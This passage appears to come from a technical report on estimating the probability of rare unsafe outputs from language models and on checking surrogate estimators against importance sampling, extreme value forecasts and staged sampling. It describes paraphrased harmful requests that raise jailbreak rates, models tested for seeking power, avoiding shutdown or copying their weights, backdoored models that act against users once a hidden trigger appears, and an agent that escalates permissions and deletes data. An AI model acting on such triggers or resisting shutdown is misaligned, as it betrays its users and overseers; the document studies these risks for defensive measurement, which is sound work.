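These figures probably overstate the typical effect. They compare the original with the highest of 25 estimates, and nobody has confirmed the tiny original values by direct sampling. If the request about xenophobic attitudes had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 draws, its true probability could still be as high as $3\times10^{-4}$, and the paraphrase would then be only about 900 times as likely to produce one. Some paraphrases also changed the request slightly. For example, one dropped a customer's admission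 of wanting to "trick" a shop and asked only about getting a refund.

The effect itself is real, though. Angell and colleagues drew 100 new answers to each of 100 original requests and to the worst paraphrase of each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because the answers were new, chance errors in picking the worst paraphrase can't explain the increase.

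The experiment shows that $P(E)$ changes with the wording of the prompt. It did not include a surrogate, so we don't know whether $S(E)$ would change too, but there is reason to doubt it. In a hybrid surrogate like that of Yidou-Weng and colleagues, $S(E)$ is an average of the backward-pass values $h_1(z)$, weighted by the starting probabilities that the prompt gives to the hidden states. The values $h_1(z)$ are the same for every prompt, so $S(E)$ can match a thousandfold rise in $P(E)$ only if the new wording puts much more weight on the few states from which the unsafe text is likely. If two paraphrases differ a thousandfold in $P(E)$ but produce nearly the same weights, their values of $S(E)$ will be nearly equal, and at least one must be badly wrong.

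A tester should therefore compare $S(E)$ with $P(E)$ across many wordings of the prompt, including some for which the event is common enough to sample. If $\log S(E)$ rises and falls with $\log P(E)$ across the wordings, the surrogate is responding to whatever makes the model comply, which agreement on a single prompt can't show.

### What a disagreement proves

A clear disagreement on one proxy refutes the claim that the surrogate is accurate for all events, but it doesn't usually prove that $S(E)$ is wrong. A surrogate may misjudge the probability of a harmless keyword because of poor smoothing and still accurately estimate the probability of an unsafe text made of common words. If the proxy is a looser event $A$ that contains the target, the two terms of the log error can also cancel. If $S(A)$ is ten times too high, $S(E)$ is correct only if $S(E\mid A)$ is ten times too low, and a tester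 would need a specific reason to expect that.

In two cases, a proxy can show that the target estimate $S(E)$ is wrong without any assumption about how errors transfer. If $A$ is a looser event that contains the target, the target can't be more likely than $A$, so $S(E)$ is too high if it exceeds $P(A)$. If $A$ is instead a forced opening, the target is at least as likely as the part of it that follows $A$, so $S(E)$ is too low if it is below $P(A)\,P(E\mid A)$. In both cases, the tester has to allow for sampling error in the reference.

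Chance also produces some disagreements. If a tester compares a perfect surrogate with 59 references using 95% confidence intervals, about three of the intervals will exclude the surrogate's estimate. Using intervals of about 99.9% reduces the chance of any false alarm to roughly 5%.

### A proxy set for the running example

To make the running example computable, suppose that the judge is a rule that marks a continuation as unsafe if it names all three components of a dangerous device. A tester could then use these proxies:

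| Proxy event | Number | Source of the reference probability | Main difference from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular component, or a particular pair, appears | 6 | First-hit sums over the 100,000 existing draws | Omits at least one component |
| Three harmless words all appear | 40 | First-hit sums over the same draws | Safety training doesn't suppress it |
| All three components appear after a reworded prompt | 5 | 10,000 new draws for each prompt | The model complies more readily |
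| All three components appear after a forced opening | 8 | 10,000 new draws for each opening | Other openings are left out |

The harmless words should come in related groups, such as three ingredients of a cake, because the components of a device also tend to appear together. Three unrelated words would not test whether the surrogate has learned that related words tend to appear together. The tester should choose the groups before looking at the surrogate's estimates, and drop any group whose reference estimate has a standard error above 25%.

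To find suitable prompts, the tester could write 25 paraphrases, draw 1,000 continuations of each, and keep the five paraphrases with the most unsafe continuations. The 10,000 continuations for each reference must be new, because the selected paraphrases' first-round counts were probably high partly by chance. The whole set needs 155,000 new continuations, which would take about an hour at the speed measured for GPT-2 Small.

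The set contains 59 proxies, but the tester shouldn't claim the $1/60$ bound, because the four groups differ from the target in known ways. It is better to report each group's errors separately. If the surrogate is accurate on the cake ingredients but its estimates after forced openings are ten times too low, it has learned how related words cluster but not how the model behaves once it starts to comply. Pooling all 59 errors would hide this, since 40 of them come from harmless words.

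Results from two of the groups can also show directly that $S(E)=10^{-8}$ is wrong. The target can't be more likely than any pair of its components, so a pair with a probability of $2\times10^{-9}$ would show that the surrogate is at least five times too high. If no forced opening is the beginning of another, the tester can add up $P(A)\,P(E\mid A)$ over all eight openings. A total of $3\times10^{-8}$ would show that the surrogate is at least three times too low, whatever happens after other openings.

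## Can errors on frequent events be extrapolated to rarer ones?

A tester who measures a surrogate's error on hundreds of events may find that it grows steadily as the events get rarer. The tester can then extend that trend to the target event and correct $S(E)$ by the predicted amount. The target no longer has to be interchangeable with the proxies, but the trend has to continue into a range that the tester can't check.

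A tester can extrapolate to rarer events in two ways. The first is to extend a trend in the probabilities themselves, predicting $P(E)$ from the probabilities of more frequent events without a surrogate. The second is to compute $S(E)$ for the target event and extrapolate only the surrogate's error, the ratio $P(E)/S(E)$. If the surrogate is reasonably accurate, its error should be easier to extrapolate, because the ratio changes far less than the probability does. But the published evidence is about extrapolating probabilities, and nobody appears to have tested extrapolating a surrogate's error.

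### Three points and several curves

In a hypothetical test, the tester sorts the checkable events by their surrogate estimates $S(E)$ rather than by $P(E)$, because only $S(E)$ is known for the target. Estimates near $10^{-2}$ are typically too low by a factor of 1.1, those near $10^{-3}$ by 1.3, and those near $10^{-4}$ by 1.8. On a $\log_{10}$ scale, these errors are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.26.

In the running example, $S(E)$ is $10^{-8}$, which is another four factors of ten down. The predicted error there depends on how the tester continues the curve:

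| Growth of the log error | Error factor at $10^{-6}$ | Error factor at $10^{-8}$ | Corrected $P(E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.9 | 4.7 | $4.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| Quadratic | 5.5 | 32 | $3.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Doubles with each tenfold fall | 10 | 12,000 | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ |

The three measurements don't determine which extrapolation is correct. The best straight line comes within about 5% of all three factors, and a quadratic curve fits them exactly, as it would fit any three points. The 100,000 safe draws in the running example rule out the last row, because they limit $P(E)$ to $3\times10^{-5}$. But they are too few to distinguish a factor of 5 from a factor of 32, which would mean about 50 and 320 unsafe outputs in a billion draws, respectively.

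Testing more events helps distinguish a quadratic curve from a straight line, but slowly. Suppose each group has 50 events, and the log errors within a group have a standard deviation of 0.2. The quadratic curve's bend is then about as large as its standard error, and the tester would need about 200 events per group to halve that standard error. Extrapolation also magnifies the noise. With 50 events per group, the quadratic curve's 95% interval for the error factor at $10^{-8}$ runs from 0.7 to about 1,500. The straight line's interval is only 3 to 7.4, but that assumes the straight line is the right model.

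Both curves are plausible. The log error grows linearly if rarer events take more unlikely steps and the surrogate underestimates the probability of each step by the same factor. The curve bends upwards if each step also takes the text further from anything in the fitting data, because the error per step then grows too. LeBrun and colleagues found a growing shortfall for rarer sentences, which is compatible with either curve.

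The trend may also break suddenly. In the earlier smoothing example, the surrogate gave any token absent from the fitting data a probability of about $6.5\times10^{-6}$ over 50 positions, whatever its true probability. It could be accurate on every token above that level and still overestimate a token with a true probability of $10^{-8}$ by a factor of 650.

### Testing the extrapolation itself

The tester can at least back-test the extrapolation by withholding the rarest events that have reference probabilities, fitting the error curve to the others, and comparing its predictions with the errors on the withheld events. In the example, the tester could fit the curve to events between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ and withhold events near $10^{-6}$. The line predicts an error factor of 2.9 for the withheld events and the quadratic curve predicts 5.5, so a measured factor of 3 would favour the line.

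The tester should choose the type of curve before seeing the withheld errors, and the gap between the fitted and withheld probabilities should be as wide as in the real extrapolation. A successful prediction from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ doesn't test extrapolation from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$. For token events, first-hit sums can provide references down to about $10^{-9}$, so the tester can withhold everything below $10^{-4}$ and test the full range. For events that depend on a harm judge, references are available only down to about $10^{-4}$. A back-test could then cover only the one or two factors of ten just above that level, while the target is four factors of ten below it.

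Passing the test shows that the errors on one family of events followed the chosen curve over the range tested. This gives some support for extrapolating another factor of ten with the same kind of event, but less for extrapolating four factors of ten or switching from harmless words to dangerous instructions. Failing is more decisive, because if the curve already goes wrong between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$, the tester has no reason to trust its prediction at $10^{-8}$.

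Similarly, Wu and Hilton chose the temperature for their importance-sampling methods using tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, then applied it to the rarer tokens in their main test. But they didn't use the more frequent tokens to predict the methods' error on the rarer ones.

### Extreme value theory

The main published test of extrapolating probabilities for language models relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart of the central limit theorem for the largest of $n$ independent draws, rather than their average. Roughly, as *Forecasting extreme outcomes* explains, if the distribution of the maximum converges as $n$ grows, it must converge to a member of one family, the generalised extreme value distributions. A forecaster who knows the upper tail well enough can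 therefore predict how maxima grow without knowing the rest of the distribution.

The rest of the distribution can be a poor guide to that tail. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* gives the example of human height, which is close to normally distributed only within two or three standard deviations of the mean. A normal curve fitted to people of typical height underestimates how extreme the tallest and shortest people are.

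Jones and colleagues used the theory to forecast how dangerous the worst of tens of thousands of prompts would be after testing at most 1,000. For each tested prompt, they computed the probability $p$ of the unwanted output and converted it to a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

The conversion maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A probability of $10^{-8}$ becomes $-2.9$, $10^{-4}$ becomes $-2.2$, and 0.5 becomes 0.37.

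They then assumed that the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of the three types that the theorem allows. In such a tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ falls along a straight line,

$$\ln\Pr(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

where $a$ is negative. They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended the line. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives the score that about one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $-(\ln n+b)/a$, which they used as their forecast of the highest score among $n$ prompts.

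With a Gumbel tail, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same fraction. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-6}$. The exponent has been multiplied by three quarters, so one prompt in 10,000 should reach $10^{-4.5}$, or about $3\times10^{-5}$, and one in 100,000 about $4\times10^{-4}$. The theorem doesn't guarantee a Gumbel tail, which Jones and colleagues justify partly by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training.

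### How accurate the forecasts were

They tested the method on harmful information about the 19 chemical and biological substances described earlier, using two Claude models and the base versions of both. To study misaligned choices, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions such as "act as a medical assistant") and asked it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own weights elsewhere.

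For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores in the test set, which amounts to extrapolating from typical prompts. These are the average absolute log errors of the two approaches:

| Quantity forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence among $n$ prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with a key-word probability above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
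| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in $n$ outputs | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Fitting only the tail was better than fitting all the scores every time, but its average log error of 1.7 is still a typical miss of about a factor of 50. Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the rest must have missed by more than two orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The tail fit's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the fit to all scores.

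Some of the better results come from easier problems. In the tests that measured harmful answers by repeated sampling, the average log error for the worst prompt was 0.17, compared with 0.47 from assuming that the worst prompt in the small set would remain the worst. But these tests drew at most 500 answers per prompt, so the smallest nonzero share they could measure was one in 500. For misaligned choices averaged over sets of ten questions, the tail fit and the fit to all scores did about equally well.

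The method's weaknesses matter more in longer forecasts. It depends on only ten prompts, so one unusual test set can change the slope, and the test set may be too small to contain the start of the true tail. In an experiment on choosing between two models that write attack prompts, forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. These forecasts tended to be too high, and the overestimate grew with forecast length.

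All the tests stayed within three orders of magnitude of query volume. Jones and colleagues expect that reaching billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation on the log scale, but they had no reference values to check this. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so the experiments don't cover users who change their behaviour. Angell and colleagues report that extreme value theory also predicted average and worst-case harm on unseen requests when they used a judge instead of a fixed sentence to define harm.

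These forecasts start from many prompts whose individual probabilities are already known or measured, and predict the highest probability in a larger collection. Validating a surrogate requires predicting its errors instead. A tester could apply the same tail fit to those errors, using the ten largest shortfalls among 1,000 proxies to forecast the largest among 100,000. This would predict the worst error in a larger collection of similar events, but not the error on a kind of event that is missing from the collection.

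### Extrapolating from the model's logits

Wu and Hilton's activation methods are closer to a surrogate, because they fit a simple distribution to ordinary runs and estimate the rare probability from its tail. They work with logits, the scores a language model gives to all tokens before choosing one. At temperature 0, the model chooses the token with the highest logit.

The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, records the gap between the highest logit and the target token's logit on each of many random prompts. It then fits a normal curve to these gaps and estimates the probability that the gap is zero. For example, if the average gap were 10 and the standard deviation 2, the target would have the highest logit only when the gap was five standard deviations below average, and the estimate would be $2.9\times10^{-7}$. If the standard deviation were 2.2 instead, the estimate would be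 almost ten times higher. If the true tail matched the original normal curve up to three standard deviations but then fell only tenfold per standard deviation, the true probability would be almost 50 times the original estimate.

Wu and Hilton's second method grew out of this problem. Hilton (2025) recalls in *Low probability estimation* that the team first modelled the logits as Gaussian and found that the body of the distribution didn't capture the tails well. The most useful result was a by-product of that work, a way of splitting each logit into two parts.

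Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) starts from the model's final-layer activations, which determine the logits, and changes their coordinates so that the components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each activation into a part along one direction, chosen to favour the target token, and a remainder. It pairs every first part with every remainder and estimates the probability as the share of pairs for which the model would output the target token. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion pairs, as many as the samples Wu and Hilton used for their brute-force references. QLD uses a sorting trick to avoid checking the pairs one by one.

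The estimate is sound if the two parts are independent, but the change of coordinates only makes them uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu point out that language model activations contain extreme outliers that can remain dependent after this step. Suppose that whenever a prompt strongly favours the target token, it favours a rival token even more. QLD would combine the part that strongly favours the target with a remainder from another prompt in which the rival is weak. The target would then win in combinations that no real prompt produces, so the estimate would be too high. Parulekar and Liu attribute QLD's overestimates of rare events to this kind of distortion.

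By Wu and Hilton's scoring, both of their importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the Gaussian fit. Hilton describes the Gaussian fit and naive sampling as the two worst methods. This ranking used the fitted transformation. Without it, importance sampling can do much worse than QLD. Wu and Hilton also found that QLD's accuracy levelled off with more computation, which they attribute to its independence assumption. A hidden Markov surrogate also relies on an independence assumption. If that assumption causes its error on a rare event, fitting the surrogate to more text won't remove the error.

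### When a separate cause takes over

Every method so far assumes that rare events are more extreme versions of frequent ones. Extrapolation fails when the rare event has a separate cause that contributes almost nothing to the frequent events.

Suppose a score measures how dangerous a text is, and ordinary variation in the model's output makes each further level of the scale ten times less likely. Suppose also that one output in a million takes a completely different route, such as a passage the model memorised in training, and always reaches the highest level:

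| Probability from ordinary variation | Total probability | Total compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $1.0001\times10^{-2}$ | 0.01% higher |
| $10^{-4}$ | $1.01\times10^{-4}$ | 1% higher |
| $10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 2 times higher |
| $10^{-8}$ | $1.01\times10^{-6}$ | 101 times higher |

A tester with measurements down to $10^{-4}$ would see an almost perfectly straight line, and a back-test that withheld the events at $10^{-4}$ would succeed, but the extrapolated value at $10^{-8}$ would be about a hundred times too low. A surrogate that had learned only the ordinary variation would be too low by the same factor. Extrapolating its error would not correct it, because the error is at most 1% at every level the tester can measure. A back-test reaching $10^{-6}$ would expose the second route if the reference was accurate to within about 20%. If the second route had a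 probability of $10^{-7}$, the excess at $10^{-6}$ would be 10%, and the tester would probably miss it.

Small language models show changes of this kind. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories, produced repetitive texts with extreme readability scores. No person would write such texts, yet the model gave them a high probability. The researchers suggest that outside the range of its training data, the model falls back on basic patterns that favour repetition. A hidden Markov model used as a surrogate might reproduce the ordinary stories well and still miss this behaviour, because it can't copy an arbitrary earlier phrase from its hidden state alone.

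### Hidden triggers

The hardest version of the problem is a model that behaves well until its input contains a particular signal. In the essay *Low Probability Estimation*, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that estimating the probability of such failures may be impossible. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, gives an example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. A model could behave perfectly until a prompt contains the correct factors, and then act against its users. Any distribution of test prompts that people can write down today gives those factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would therefore be astronomically small, and training the model to reduce it would probably not remove the behaviour.

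The essay also gives a less contrived example. Suppose a model fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each extreme appears in only two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the three are independent, the probability that they all occur together is $0.0002^3$, or $8\times10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, the probability is $2\times10^{-4}$, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on which prompts people send, so examining the model may not reveal it.

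According to the author, ARC usually replies that an estimate need only reflect what the model itself "knows" about its chances of meeting the trigger. If a model is waiting for an opportunity, its own expectations are what matter. The author accepts this as a reasonable aim but, after a year at ARC, still couldn't say precisely what the phrase means. The author adds that a model probably doesn't know how often it will misbehave by accident, so this standard wouldn't give a developer a useful failure rate.

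The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents methods that examine a model's internals and don't depend on running it on concrete inputs. Hilton illustrates the idea with a model that misbehaves when it infers that the year is 2032. A tester who relies on inputs would have to forge newspaper articles realistic enough to trigger the misbehavior. With a method for reading the model's internals, the tester might instead find three neurons that each detect one sign of the date, notice that the model misbehaves when all three are active, and estimate how often that happens without an example of a prompt that activates them all.

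Estimating an event's probability can be easy even when finding an example is infeasible. Wu and Hilton use the example of SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input begins with 100 zeros. Finding such an input by trial would take about $10^{30}$ attempts, and nobody knows a practical shortcut. But anyone who can read the rule can estimate its probability by treating the bits as fair coin tosses, which gives $2^{-100}$, or about $8\times10^{-31}$. This estimate assumes that the hash behaves like a random function, which is widely believed but unproven.

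To avoid the tiny probabilities, Hilton also suggests that a tester might define a distribution by a condition, such as "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", even without being able to produce an example. An estimator that used the model's structure could then estimate how the model behaves under that condition. The same approach might apply to prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048, but the tester would first have to suspect that those factors are the trigger. Hilton concedes that someone may have to point out a hidden trigger before any method can estimate its probability efficiently.

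So far this is mostly a research programme. *ARC progress update* explains that in 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than random sampling can. That October, Hilton reported success in estimating the probability that all the outputs of a one-layer network were switched on, given random inputs. He said the team was close to a method for estimating averages in deeper networks, but only those with random weights, and that they hadn't shown an advantage over sampling on realistic trained transformers.

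A standard hidden Markov surrogate doesn't benefit from this approach, because researchers fit it to the language model's outputs without examining the mechanism that produced them. This may do no harm for a fixed prompt that doesn't contain the trigger, since the hidden behaviour then isn't part of $P(E)$. But the model could also write the trigger itself, for example as an unusual phrase early in its answer. The trigger's effect is then part of $P(E)$, and if the phrase never appears in the fitting data, neither the surrogate nor a trend in its errors would reveal that effect.

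## Which independent estimates and bounds can contradict a surrogate?

To contradict $S(E)$ directly, a tester needs a second estimate or bound, obtained from the language model, for the probability of the same event. Proxies and trends do not measure that event. Several methods can estimate $P(E)$ with fewer draws than direct sampling, and one gives a lower bound with no sampling error. Researchers have tested these methods against direct sampling or known probabilities, but nobody appears to have compared any of them with a tractable surrogate.

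### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws texts from a proposal distribution $R$ in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by $R(y)$:

$$P(E)=\sum_{y\in E}P(y)=\sum_{y\in E}R(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{R(y)}.$$

The right-hand side is an average over texts drawn from $R$, in which a text in $E$ contributes its weight $P(y)/R(y)$ and any other text contributes zero. To estimate it, the tester draws $n$ texts from $R$, adds the weights of those the judge marks unsafe, and divides by $n$. A text that is a million times more likely under $R$ than under $P$ has a weight of one millionth. A tester with access to both models' token probabilities can compute each weight exactly.

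The estimate is unbiased if $R(y)>0$ for every text in $E$ that the language model can produce. This is the coverage requirement. If the proposal can't produce some of those texts, the estimate is too low on average by their total probability.

A positive probability is enough to make the estimate unbiased but not to make it accurate. Let $r=R(E)$ be the event's probability under the proposal. Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts, which give a relative standard error of

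$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-r)+\chi^2_E}{n\,r}}.$$

Here $\chi^2_E$ is the chi-square divergence between the two models' distributions over unsafe texts alone. It is zero if the proposal makes every unsafe text more likely by the same factor. With direct sampling, $r=P(E)$ and $\chi^2_E=0$, so the formula reduces to the usual $1/\sqrt{nP(E)}$. With $r=0.5$ and $\chi^2_E=0$, 100 draws give a 10% error, however rare the event is under the language model. The ideal proposal is the language model's distribution restricted to $E$. Every draw would then have a weight of $P(E)$, but building this proposal requires already knowing $P(E)$.

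Uneven coverage can make the estimate very unreliable. Suppose an event has a probability of $10^{-8}$, split equally between two routes, and the proposal gives one route a probability of 0.5 and the other $10^{-6}$. With 1,000 draws per run, the second route appears in only about one run in 1,000, with an enormous weight. The estimate is therefore usually half the true value and occasionally 500 times too high, as in the earlier scoring example, even though half of all draws are unsafe.

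### How far direct sampling has checked the estimates

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by adjusting a model's internal activations so that it produces unsafe answers more often. They can also mix the original model's token probabilities into the proposal at each step, which guarantees coverage, but the guarantee is weak for long texts. If half of every token's probability comes from the original model, each token can multiply the weight by at most 2, but 50 tokens can multiply it by up to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. They therefore use 10% of the requests to search for the settings that give the most stable weights, and keep one proposal for each model.

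Their main test covered the five models and 313 harmful requests described earlier. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted draws with the share of harmful answers in 10,000 direct draws. The two estimates generally agreed, and they report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A second test measured flattery and invented facts in answers to 20 leading questions for each trait. The advantage of importance sampling in that test was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

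But they excluded every request for which the direct draws contained no harmful answer. If these were the same draws they used for their earlier count of harmful answers, the comparison left out the rarest cases, about 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B and 73% of those to Phi-4. The excluded requests could still have exposed some errors. With no harmful answer in 10,000 draws, the 95% upper bound on $P(E)$ is about $3\times10^{-4}$, so an importance-sampling estimate of 0.01 would have been clearly wrong.

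The smallest possible reference value was then $10^{-4}$, from a single hit, with a 95% confidence interval from about $2.5\times10^{-6}$ to $5.6\times10^{-4}$. Some of the published estimates are far smaller. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is $5.0\times10^{-12}$, and no direct evidence supports it. The paper doesn't report whether that request had a direct hit. If it had none, the comparison left it out, and if it had one, the estimate was almost certainly far too low, because an event that rare has a 1 in 20 million chance of appearing in 10,000 draws. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request is zero, presumably because the judge found nothing harmful in the proposal's output.

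A surrogate estimate of $10^{-8}$ would fall in this unchecked range. Importance sampling might still be accurate there, since its error formula doesn't depend on $P(E)$. But the comparison can't show that the proposal covers the unsafe texts that 10,000 direct draws missed.

### Gains on events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling at such probabilities, using the token events whose reference values come from first-hit sums. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a modified copy of the language model to serve as the proposal. In each of 300 training rounds, it draws 128 continuations from the current proposal and adjusts the proposal's parameters to increase a search signal. It also penalizes departures from the original model's token probabilities, and the penalty becomes stronger when the importance weights grow uneven.

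The table gives the number of draws needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference. The last column compares total computing time, including training the proposal. For single tokens, the figures are averages over ten events.

| Event (GPT-2 Small) | Probability | Direct draws | Weighted draws | Gain in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10-token text | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
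| One token, 50-token text | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order | $1.25\times10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | $3.72\times10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three tokens in order | $1.03\times10^{-4}$ | 29,000 | 256 | 0.4 times |

Over all 80 single-token tests with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the median speedup was 5,670 times. For more frequent events, training the proposal can take more computing time than it saves, as the last row shows. Events that require three tokens in any order were harder than those with a fixed order because the proposal has to cover every ordering. The three-component rule in the running example most resembles the any-order events.

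These gains depend on a search signal that works before the event has ever appeared. (Yang and colleagues call this signal a surrogate, but it is unrelated to tractable surrogates.) For a token event, the signal is the average log probability of the target token at each step. It has a useful value for every text, including those without the token, and increasing it makes the event more likely. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose informative signals to isolate the problem of learning a good proposal. They also tested cross-entropy methods, which repeatedly move the proposal towards the highest-scoring texts in each batch. On single-token events in 50-token texts, these methods gave no measurable advantage over direct sampling.

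A harm judge doesn't come with such a signal, so the paper suggests using a necessary condition of the event. For an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and deletes important data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. If the signal is also high for harmless texts, some draws are wasted because the judge discards those texts. It is worse if the signal is low for some of the unsafe texts, because training may then make them less likely under the proposal, and the penalty can't reverse that. The results at $10^{-9}$ therefore show that importance sampling can work at that rarity with a good signal, but not that anyone has such a signal for harmful instructions.

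### A high estimate refutes more than a low one

Suppose importance sampling gives an estimate of $10^{-6}$ in the running example, where $S(E)=10^{-8}$. The proposal may have poor coverage, but the tester can still draw a conclusion. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being 20 times its average or more. Importance-sampling estimates are never negative, and their average is $P(E)$, or less if the proposal can't produce some unsafe texts. So with at least 95% confidence,

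$$P(E)\ge\frac{\hat P}{20},$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimate. An estimate of $10^{-6}$ implies that $P(E)$ is at least $5\times10^{-8}$, which would make the surrogate at least five times too low.

Repeating the estimate with fresh draws can raise the lower bound on $P(E)$. The chance that $m$ independent estimates are all at least $k$ times $P(E)$ is at most $1/k^m$. With five estimates, the tester can therefore divide the smallest by $20^{1/5}$, or about 1.8, instead of dividing a single estimate by 20. If all five are at least $10^{-7}$, then $P(E)$ is at least $5.5\times10^{-8}$ with 95% confidence. The tester must fix the proposal before making these draws and include every run.

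A low importance-sampling estimate does not by itself show that the surrogate is too high. If importance sampling gives $10^{-10}$ and $S(E)$ is $10^{-8}$, the surrogate may be a hundred times too high, or the proposal may have missed most of the unsafe texts. Importance sampling is therefore better suited to showing that $S(E)$ is too low, which is usually the more dangerous error.

### Reaching the event in stages

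Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. The tester chooses increasingly strict events $A_1,A_2,\dots,A_k$, each contained in the one before, with $A_k=E$. Then

$$P(E)=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_k\mid A_{k-1}).$$

Eight steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a product of $10^{-8}$. With 1,000 independent draws at each step, the relative standard error is about 9.5% per step and 27% for the product. The estimate takes 8,000 draws in total, while direct sampling would need about 1.4 billion for the same precision.

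This calculation is optimistic because it assumes independent draws from each conditional distribution. The method usually copies the samples that reached one level and randomly changes the copies to look for the next, so the copies remain related. It also needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the event, and a judge that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" gives no intermediate levels. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that applied the method to computer vision networks, using a safety score to define the levels.

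Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a related method from physics to text. They generate many texts in parallel from the original model, pausing at set points to group the partial texts by how likely they seem to lead to the event. They then give each group about the same number of copies of its texts and divide the group's total weight equally among those copies.

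For example, 1,000 partial texts each have a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look promising. The method replaces those 10 with 500 copies that split their total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. It replaces the other 990 with 500 copies that each have a weight of 0.00198. Every copy then continues independently, and the final estimate is the total weight of the texts in the event. The method is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, so the rule for high estimates applies here too.

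The choice of groups does determine whether the method is efficient. In one test, the event was a high toxicity score for a story written by TinyStories-33M, a larger version of the TinyStories-8M model described earlier. The reference probability was $1.24\times10^{-5}$, from 1,048,576 direct draws, and each run of the method used 14,336 samples. The best grouping used the model's activations early in the text and the toxicity score later, and its variance was about 2.2 times lower than that of direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone, or at random, gave a higher variance than direct sampling.

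A twofold gain is small, although the method found toxic stories much more often. Direct sampling with the same budget would find no toxic stories in about 84% of runs, compared with about 3% for the best grouping. But many of the hits were copies that shared an opening, and their weights varied widely. The reference estimate is also uncertain because it is based on 13 hits, which gives a relative standard error of about 28%. The reported errors of 1% to 4% in the average estimates are therefore smaller than the test could reliably measure.

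The harmful requests in the study were much less rare. For Llama-3.1-8B, the main results cover three categories of harm with reference probabilities between $2.5\times10^{-3}$ and $3.8\times10^{-2}$, each estimated from 10,000 direct draws. The method's average estimates over five runs differed from the references by 14% to 26%. The team also ran Angell and colleagues' method, which had errors of 31% to 129%. Neither result is much evidence about an event at $10^{-8}$, where halving the number of draws needed would still leave billions.

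Because this method always samples from the original model, a tester can reuse its samples when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from $4.4\times10^{-5}$ to $2.9\times10^{-4}$. The reused samples gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference when the early groups came from the model's activations. Samples from Angell and colleagues' proposal gave an estimate 58% too low, because the search for that proposal had favoured only the original event. A tester who wants to check a surrogate against a second judge may therefore need a new proposal.

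### Markov chain methods

The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* starts with a complete text, then repeatedly cuts it at a random point and has the language model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects each new ending according to a score, such as reading difficulty. To find difficult texts, it always accepts an ending that raises the score and only sometimes accepts one that lowers it. In the long run, this samples from a distribution that favours high scores by a known factor. The researchers gradually strengthened this preference over ten levels, then combined the results with ordinary samples to reconstruct the original probabilities.

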